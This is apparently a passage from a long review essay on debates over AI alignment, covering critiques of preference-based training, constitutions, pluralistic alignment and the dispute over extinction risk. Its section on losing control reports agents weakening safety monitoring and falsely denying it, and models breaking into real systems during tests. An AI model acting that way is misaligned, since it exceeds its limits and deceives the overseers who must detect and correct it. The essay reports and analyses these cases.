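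Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also partly defend current practice. Annotators in RLHF rarely report what they personally want. Their instructions ask which answer is more helpful or less harmful, so they judge by a standard, as a teacher does when marking an essay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that these methods already align models with norms for a role, and that researchers describe the methods badly. They propose that people negotiate such norms openly for each kind of system. They think a good assistant would admit uncertainty about what a user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user, and refuse to harm others. Their proposal is more practical than asking engineers to capture human values in general, but they do not say who should negotiate or what happens if the negotiators fail to agree.

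### Helpful, honest and harmless

The best-known standards come from Anthropic, whose researchers proposed in 2021 that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They chose the three words partly for being "simple and memorable". In *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues object to how researchers turned each word into training data. Roel Dobbe, who had applied system safety to AI, is a co-author.

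Annotators for harmlessness chose the less harmful of two answers, although both might do harm. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, adding 10 to both answers' rewards does not change the probability that an annotator prefers either one, so comparing two answers cannot show whether both are acceptable or neither is. Including a refusal among the answers helps, because annotators can then show that they would rather have no answer. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that many harms depend on where and how people use a system, which an annotator who sees only two pieces of text cannot judge.

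Helpfulness can conflict with harmlessness. A model that avoids everything risky may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, or to tell a story about a trans person. Helpfulness can also turn into sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, because annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with them and models are trained on their choices.

On honesty, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that a model cannot express the right degree of doubt because it has no introspection, but this is too strong. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and others at Anthropic found that large models could estimate fairly well how likely their own answers were to be right. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, planted concepts in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The best model correctly named the planted concept about 20 per cent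 of the time. Models therefore have some access to their own states, but not enough for a user to rely on their explanations. The group's suspicion of alignment training has better support. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before this training and less closely afterwards.

They are also right to ask about the annotators. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that workers who need the money, wherever they live, have reason to give the ratings they think an American employer wants, so recruiting in more countries would not fully solve the problem. The group recommends smaller models for limited purposes, with requirements that people can state and check. Such models would suit a hospital or a court better than the millions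 of people who now use one assistant for many different tasks.

### What 94 papers mean by "values"

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how widespread these assumptions are. The group includes researchers from Google and Google DeepMind as well as Abeba Birhane, who had earlier studied the values expressed in machine learning papers. They started from four much-cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 in which value alignment was a central subject. Two members of the group read each paper and answered the same list of questions about it.

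The table gives their main results and how well the readers agreed. Alpha measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Finding | Share of papers | Readers' agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Uses preferences to stand for values | 82% | 86% | 0.37 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.27 |
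| Names no group whose values count | 91% | 80% | 0.22 |
| Maximises utility, a single score of how good an outcome is | 87% | 84% | 0.43 |
| Describes values thinly | 66% | 53% | 0.07 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.20 |

They classed only 3 per cent of the papers as "thick". They conclude that alignment research has ignored anthropology, which has studied values for much longer, and has adopted an economist's picture of people, in which values belong to individuals, stay fixed and fit on one scale.

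The sample makes part of this result almost inevitable. One of the four starting papers introduced learning from human preferences for simulated robots and games, and the other three are about training language assistants, mostly with preference data. Researchers who cite these papers are likely to use preferences too. A search that began with philosophical work on alignment would have found more definitions. The sample also ends in 2024, so it misses most of the recent work on disagreement between people.

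Smart and colleagues put overall agreement between their readers at around 85 per cent, but the 15 agreement figures they publish average 70 per cent. A low alpha can be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same, because two people who each answered "no" at random nine times in ten would still agree 82 per cent of the time. That caveat does not apply to the finding about thin and thick values, where readers agreed on barely half the papers. Smart and colleagues also report that 29 papers stated how many people rated the answers, and that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters did not. These figures cannot both be right, because together they would require about 126 papers with human raters, more than the whole sample.

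The finding about preferences is sounder, since the readers mostly agreed on it and it fits how the methods work. The most useful criticism concerns the 91 per cent that name no group, because researchers could easily fix this. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, one of the four starting papers, did name the groups involved. It describes the model as aligned with the preferences of OpenAI's labellers and researchers, not with human values in general. OpenAI employed about 40 labellers, who agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

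Alignment researchers can also defend leaving "values" undefined. In a 2023 paper that Smart and colleagues quote, Collin Burns and others at OpenAI say they do not need to solve the philosophy of values to stop a very capable model from doing something catastrophic. If engineers cannot make a model follow any chosen values reliably, they cannot make it follow fair ones either. This is a good reason to study control separately, but it does not excuse a company that has already released an assistant. By then the company has settled many questions about values through its annotators and its voting rule, whether or not anyone discussed them.

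### Fair principles and measured disagreement

The objection that preferences are not values is also older than most of the 94 papers. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, made it in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He compares six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, observed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. He writes that people sometimes prefer what harms them, and that some of their preferences concern how other people should live. Following a person's interests avoids many of these problems, but stealing may be in someone's interest.

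Gabriel therefore favours moral principles. Since people disagree about morality, he wants researchers to look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, without first proving which morality is true. He considers three ways to find them: building on ideas that many traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society; and combining people's views by voting. These proposals are more specific than the word "alignment", so critics have something definite to dispute.

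Other researchers have tried to keep disagreement in the model instead of averaging it away. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues set out three forms of this "pluralistic alignment" in 2024. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question whether a city should have more car-free streets:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of views that people actually hold, such as expanding the streets, expanding them with exemptions, or keeping cars.
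- A steerable model answers from a perspective that the user specifies, for example one that puts people with limited mobility first.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works up to October 2026. Only 29 both stated which of these they were aiming for and compared the model with a measured group of people. To show why the choice of group matters, Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size. In one, 80 per cent of people choose option A, and in the other 20 per cent do. A model that reverses the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but exactly right about the whole population, where half choose A. A company could therefore publish a perfect national score for a model that misrepresents the country's minorities.

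*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many researchers measure such mismatches but few train a model to remove them. It uses measured answers to questions about values, while an earlier method used other language models to imitate parts of the population. Imitation is cheaper, but it still requires someone to check that each model resembles the people it represents.

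In 2024 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published PRISM, a dataset that gave researchers better data on disagreement. For it, 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves in a survey, talked with 21 language models and rated the answers. The ratings are linked to the survey, so researchers can see who preferred what. Participants' backgrounds influenced which subjects they raised, and the ranking of the models changed with the people who rated them. The dataset shows that the choice of raters matters, but it does not represent the populations of the 75 countries, because Kirk's group recruited online and worked mainly in English.

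In 2025 Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. Ordinary preference data cannot capture this full range, even with more diverse annotators, because they choose between two similar answers and cannot pick a view that neither expresses. The group therefore had a model write deliberately different answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons in a dataset called Community Alignment.

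A model can also represent a population well and still fail in a single conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model which gives in whenever a user pushes back shows that user only their own opinion, and it reports signs of this in two leading models. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that because companies want a consistent product, their models can be expected to show too little variety of opinion unless the companies commit to preserving disagreement.

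### Asking the public

Anthropic introduced a different method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. The company wrote a list of principles, which it called a constitution, and had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to them. A model also replaced human annotators in judging which of two answers was less harmful. Readers could now see and dispute the principles, but a few employees had chosen them.

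In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write principles and vote on each other's. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained one model on the resulting list and another on Anthropic's own list. The two lists overlapped by about half. The public's principles put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Both models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test.

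*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment but warns that it is a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues kept statements with broad support, including support across groups of voters with different opinions. This method protects minorities better than a simple vote count, but it also removes the hardest questions. Participants split over whether an AI system should put the common good or individual liberty first, so the constitution included neither view, although the model still has to respond when a user raises the question.

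The public had some influence on commercial models, but the companies decided which of its views to adopt. Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. In a similar exercise in 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from different countries judge model answers, and it revised some of its published rules where participants disagreed with them.

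### Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its family of models. The main author was the philosopher Amanda Askell, who had argued in 2019 that AI safety needed social scientists. It replaced a list of short principles with a long essay in which the company explains its reasons to the model and mostly asks it to use judgement. Anthropic uses the text in training, and Claude helps write and rank the training examples.

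It sets four priorities, in order, for cases of conflict:

1. Being broadly safe, which mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI.
2. Being broadly ethical.
3. Following Anthropic's more specific guidelines.
4. Being genuinely helpful.

There are also a few absolute prohibitions, such as never giving serious help to someone who wants to make weapons capable of mass casualties.

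Anthropic prefers judgement to rules mainly because rules fail in situations that their writers did not foresee, and because a narrow rule may teach a model something broader about itself. If Claude had to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that did not help the user, it might learn that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. There is evidence that narrow training can change a model's behaviour more broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

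Anthropic has Claude put safety before ethics because training is unreliable. Claude might have acquired bad values without anyone noticing, including Claude, and people would then need to be able to correct it. This partly answers critics who object to trusting a company's idea of good values, since Anthropic does not fully trust the result of its training either, but the people who do the correcting are mostly Anthropic's own staff.

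The constitution also addresses the complaint about preferences. Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's immediate request along with their deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. Anthropic does not define "good" or "ethical", and says it means what people ordinarily mean by these words. Where moral traditions disagree, it favours cooperation and terms that a wide range of people could accept, which is close to Gabriel's idea of fair principles. By the standard of Smart and colleagues, this is a much thicker account of values than a reward score. It is still one company's account, although Anthropic says it consulted outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

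Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a better text cannot remove the need for a person or a model to interpret it. He draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, which began with scripture and law. General principles do not determine how to apply them, and he cites findings that in a substantial share of preference data the principles conflict or favour neither answer. A constitution that relies on judgement makes this need for interpretation explicit, but it also makes violations harder to prove, because two reasonable readers may disagree about what the text required.

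Human rights law offers a stricter standard. In 2022 Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Gabriel argued that AI research should build on human rights, because they are recognized across cultures and direct attention to who is harmed and how to prevent it. Anthropic's earlier constitution took several principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the new one, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh privacy, equal treatment and political freedom along with many other considerations. Rights are supposed to limit such weighing, and people whose rights are violated should have a remedy. Under the United Nations' 2011 principles for business, companies should consult the people they affect and provide ways to complain. Claude's constitution gives users no procedure for appealing an answer. But rights also conflict, as free expression and privacy often do, so someone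 would have to interpret a charter of rights too.

Social scientists have focused more on how institutions use such documents. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give the public access to its archives, relying on the company's claim that Constitutional AI had aligned them with human values, although no independent party had evaluated the approach. That decision came before the 2026 constitution, but a longer and more persuasive text makes it easier for buyers to make the same mistake of treating evidence of what a company intends as sufficient evidence of what its model does.

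Razeghi adds that an audit with a fixed set of test texts can miss failures that appear only in the answers a model writes for its users. In 2025 Anthropic researchers studied such answers in 700,000 anonymised conversations and identified 3,307 different values that Claude had expressed, from professionalism to "filial piety". Claude openly resisted a user's values in about 3 per cent of the conversations that involved opinions or judgement. But a Claude model also classified the values, and outsiders cannot read the conversations to check the results.

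## 2023–2026: The dispute over extinction risk

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned that machines might replace people and that humanity might lose control of civilisation. Researchers call such dangers existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. Many of the critics thought these fears drew attention away from harm AI was already doing, and the letter turned the disagreement into a public dispute.

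### The statements of 2023

The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. They also asked for outside audits, liability for harm, watermarks on machine-made media and public money for technical safety research. More than 31,000 people have signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Elon Musk. The institute cited twelve works as evidence of the risks, and one was the stochastic parrots paper.

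Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks, but objected that its talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and shifted responsibility from companies to machines. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harm already under way, and pointed to the exploitation of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for the text their products generate.

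This was not quite fair to the letter's signers, who had asked whether machines should be allowed to flood the public with propaganda and had said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. But the letter did not mention the people who filter disturbing text for the models, or the artists whose work companies had used without asking. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring present harm was a privilege some people did not have (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

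On 30 May hundreds of scientists and executives signed a single sentence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later helped measure the gap between AI safety and responsible AI, is also listed as a signatory of the *Statement on AI Risk*. The sentence proposed no measures, so people who disagreed about what to do could all support it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the world also had to deal with present harms such as misinformation.

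In July the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, answered with *AI safety on whose terms?* in the journal *Science*. They pointed out that large companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that the technical research agenda was inadequate for dealing with either this harm or the dangers of advanced systems, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both. That November Lazar helped to organise a meeting at Stanford where safety researchers and fairness researchers discussed what such an approach would involve. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the meeting.

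### The distraction argument

The critics' most common argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it as two claims. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet. The second is that these effects leave less attention and money for the harm AI does today.

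Swoboda and colleagues reject most of this. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, but they attribute both the investment and the alarm to the success of ChatGPT. They also argue that attention is not fixed, and that a public worried about one danger from AI may become more alert to others. They concede that some choices conflict, since removing biased text from a dataset, for example, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which is a party to the dispute.

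In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* took the critics' side and urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to study extinction risk, but it doesn't settle how much of a limited budget to spend on it.

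In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether headlines about extinction make people worry less about other harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they all sounded alike. All participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

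The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed each rating in the study that first measured it and in the June study, which measured it again.

| Rating | Scale | First study | June study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
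| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected their results for the number of tests. After the correction, both figures in the first row and the first figure in the second row were statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance and did not recur. People in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

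These experiments are good evidence of what readers think shortly after seeing a few headlines. But participants could rate every danger as serious without choosing between them, whereas parliaments and foundations have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. To test that, researchers would have to track the grants and staff of particular organisations before and after 2023.

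In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, and overtook ethics papers for the first time. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, or from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent, so the growth of safety research did not shrink ethics research overall. At the technical conferences, however, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025.

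Most of these safety papers don't deal directly with catastrophe either. Silva and Oduro found only 28 on deception by models, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrusted systems. That count understates the interest in catastrophe, because researchers also study alignment training and the inner workings of models to prevent it. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh draws on a review of 383 earlier papers to argue that equating safety with preventing extinction overlooks the engineers who repair today's unreliable systems.

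Experts don't divide neatly into two camps either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8 per cent), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent), which is one of the critics' main subjects. Campaigners also have a practical reason to discuss nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, but that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships or mental health.

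### Do the warnings serve the companies?

The second argument concerns companies' motives. Writing in The Conversation in 2023, the AI researcher Aaron Snoswell objected that the idea of alignment makes companies look like guardians against rogue machines, when they are building the systems that may do harm. A writer for Flux added that warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than repairing a present harm. Musk was an easy example for critics because he had registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed the call for a pause.

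Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. In addition, many signers of the extinction statement were academics with nothing to sell.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against mass casualties and other extreme damage. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though OpenAI's chief executive had signed the centre's statement on extinction risk a year earlier. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it did not cover smaller models, but signed several other bills on present problems such as deepfakes.

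The critics were therefore right that a company can endorse a warning and resist a law based on it, but wrong to treat everyone who issued such warnings as having the same interests. The campaigners wanted rules that most large companies did not want. The veto also counts against the claim that fear of extinction had captured legislators, at least in California.

### The TESCREAL argument

A third argument is about where the fear of extinction came from. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who used to be a longtermist, made it in a 2024 article called "The TESCREAL Bundle". The name combines the initials of seven movements:

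- Transhumanists want to improve human bodies and minds with technology.
- Extropians and cosmists look forward to new kinds of minds and the settlement of space.
- Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Rationalists try to improve how people reason and decide.
- Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good.
- Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

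DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises Gebru and Torres's thesis that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost anything a person can, is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out the four links they see between the movements in the bundle. First, eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, developed early transhumanism, and the later movements share members with it. Second, all the movements promise paradise or threaten doom. Third, leading figures show discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ. Fourth, current and former billionaires have given the movements tens of billions of dollars. Gebru and Torres conclude that the language of safety lets companies pursue AGI while avoiding responsibility for the harm they do in the process.

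The usual reply is that an idea's origin does not decide whether it is true. *Against TESCREALISM* calls the argument a genetic fallacy and compares it to calling somebody a eugenicist because of a great-great-grandfather. Vilaça (2026) argues that another article by Torres commits a fallacy of composition, which attributes to a whole group what is true of some members. He objects that Torres bases an account of transhumanists on two texts by Nick Bostrom.

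Brennan is more generous in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Outsiders can use the label to notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state, such as that the future will soon become very strange. But people who share these assumptions may want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Anyone who believes AI might kill everybody within 30 years has reason to worry for people alive now, even without caring about the distant future.

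The reply about origins is right that a movement's history is no reason to dismiss the risk itself, because whether people can control a machine depends on the machine and on them. That history is better evidence of why funders chose some problems over others and of what a group of like-minded people may have missed. Ethnographers have since studied effective altruism with these questions in mind.

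Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on the history of eugenics. Like Dobbe, they consider a system meant for every use inherently unsafe, in their case because nobody can design suitable tests for it. They recommend building systems with a clear and limited purpose. Many safety researchers also worry that they cannot test general-purpose models well enough. The two sides disagree mainly about whether companies could be persuaded or forced to build something else.

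### Can people lose control of AI?

Some critics reject the fear of extinction on technical grounds. The writer for Flux saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intention or evade every attempt to contain it. In 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who was not involved in the dispute at Google, called the danger very unlikely. She did not believe a superintelligent system would disregard human values. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice such a system and turn it off. He has since come to regard AI as an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

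Swoboda and colleagues call Schmidt's point the checkpoint argument. Before a machine could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it resources and weapons, and fail to switch it off, and they could intervene at any of these stages. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the early checkpoints matter but doubt the later ones, because a system far more capable than humans might manipulate people or find resources by itself.

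In 2026 companies disclosed failures outside the laboratory. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Days later OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that one of these agents then falsely denied having done so.

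*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

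None of these cases came close to threatening humanity, and they do not show how likely extinction is. They do show that a capable and overly persistent agent can exceed the limits people set for it without being conscious or hostile. The OpenAI cases are also a problem for the checkpoint argument, because people can switch off a system only if they notice what it is doing, and these agents had interfered with monitoring.

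Critics can point out that people also made mistakes, such as Anthropic's faulty test setup. Some conclude that fixing human failings would remove most of the danger without special research on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if every accident counts as a human failing, the claim is true but useless, since somebody still has to find out which failings matter. In these cases, Anthropic needed both an engineer to check the connection and a researcher to find out why the models ignored the evidence.

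### Governments change course

At first governments tried to address both kinds of concern. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that covered issues from civil rights and lost jobs to biological threats (Wang, 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*). Britain held the first AI Safety Summit two days later. Vice President Kamala Harris, in Britain for the summit, asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with faked explicit pictures. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) quotes her call to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

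Wang explains this broad agreement with Star's idea of the boundary object. People who meant different things by "safety" could work together as long as nobody had to define it, but a law has to define it. A model could meet SB 1047's standard and still discriminate against job applicants, or satisfy the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and still help somebody cause a catastrophe. Legislators can still write rules for both kinds of harm. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans certain uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and separately requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

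The agreement did not last. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In July Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology and lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among its concepts. Its complaints include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Google's Gemini had done in 2024.

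Britain's decision is the best evidence that concern about extreme risks distracts institutions from other harms, because an organisation with limited staff kept its work on extreme risks and dropped its work on bias. The American changes fit this argument less well. The Trump administration also removed "safety" from its institute's name, and it opposed work on fairness for political reasons, not because concern about extinction had replaced it.

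The order on "woke AI" also concerns whose values a model expresses, a question critics had been asking for years. The government answers it with its own definitions. Calling systemic racism an ideology, when researchers have measured unequal treatment in hospitals and courts, is itself a judgement about values and evidence. Critics who had asked for more public control over AI had mostly imagined a government that shared their concerns.

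### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered an alternative to both sides in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity, which transformed industry, but only over decades, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and their work before electric motors paid off. Researchers may improve a method quickly, but others must then turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take longest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

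They therefore doubt that a sudden leap in intelligence would give a machine control of the world. They want people to keep control by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system may access. They would also rather build resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, than keep powerful models in a few hands. They argue that restricting access would concentrate power and make everyone depend on a few companies not to fail.

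This let critics doubt predictions of superintelligence without claiming that AI does not work. The argument is incomplete, however, because slow adoption delays a technology's benefits and its effects on jobs but does not stop someone else's agent from breaking into a company's computers. Familiar security measures can limit such damage only if people put them in place in time.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) goes further in accepting that AI is changing fast. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change, and see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers can be checked and open-ended ones. They call resilience the most neglected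 defence. The case for resilience does not depend on their forecast, since hospitals and power companies need to withstand attacks whether superintelligence is two years away or impossible.

### Whose safety counts?

Safety researchers usually speak of protecting humanity as a whole. Wang recalls that feminist critics of earlier AI, including Suchman, asked who the supposedly universal person in its theories was. Silva and Oduro apply this question to AI safety research by studying whether it considers harm to Black people. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he were humanity itself.

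They found that 11 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. They also criticise the safety frameworks in which companies say when they would restrict a model. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions.

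The figure of zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because Silva and Oduro instructed their classifier to put most work on social bias under ethics. A paper about harm to Black users would therefore rarely have counted as safety. They acknowledge this and also report the words each abstract used, however it was classified. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in the language of safety. This is better evidence that researchers treat social bias and safety as separate subjects, though it does not show why. Silva and Oduro think the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, but it may also reflect how many people an event could kill at once.

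Their most practical finding is that papers on how toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English, and one on harm from alignment training, present the harm as an ethical problem, so safety engineers may never read them. Whether or not one accepts Wynter's philosophy, a safety measure has failed if it silences some of the people it should protect.

### The statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, published another statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause on its own if necessary. Anthropic has long argued that if others will build powerful AI anyway, it is better for companies that care about safety to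 be among the leaders.

The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the psychologist Steven Pinker both signed. Pinker had written that the way to deal with a doomsday computer was simply not to build one. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (November 2026).

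The signers did not have to agree on how likely extinction is, or on whether AI should develop faster. Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of agreement in 2021, in which people support a conclusion without sharing the same reasons for it. Concern about extinction also became harder to describe as serving the companies, because the group that had obtained signatures from three of their leaders in 2023 was now campaigning against one of them.

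## 2023–2026: AI safety studied as a scientific community

From 2022, social scientists studied AI safety researchers much as Forsythe had studied the builders of expert systems. They looked at how these researchers work and who checks them, because how far to trust their warnings of catastrophe depends partly on both. Others used software to track who writes papers with whom and who discusses whose ideas.

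### The habits of a community

An epistemic culture is the set of shared habits by which a research community decides what counts as knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularized the term in a 1999 book comparing particle physics and molecular biology. The physicists worked in groups of hundreds and spent much of their time measuring the errors of their own detectors. The biologists worked mostly at their own benches, and when an experiment failed they tended to change something and try again. Both sciences produced reliable results, so a community's habits should be judged by which mistakes they fail to catch, rather than by how unusual they are.

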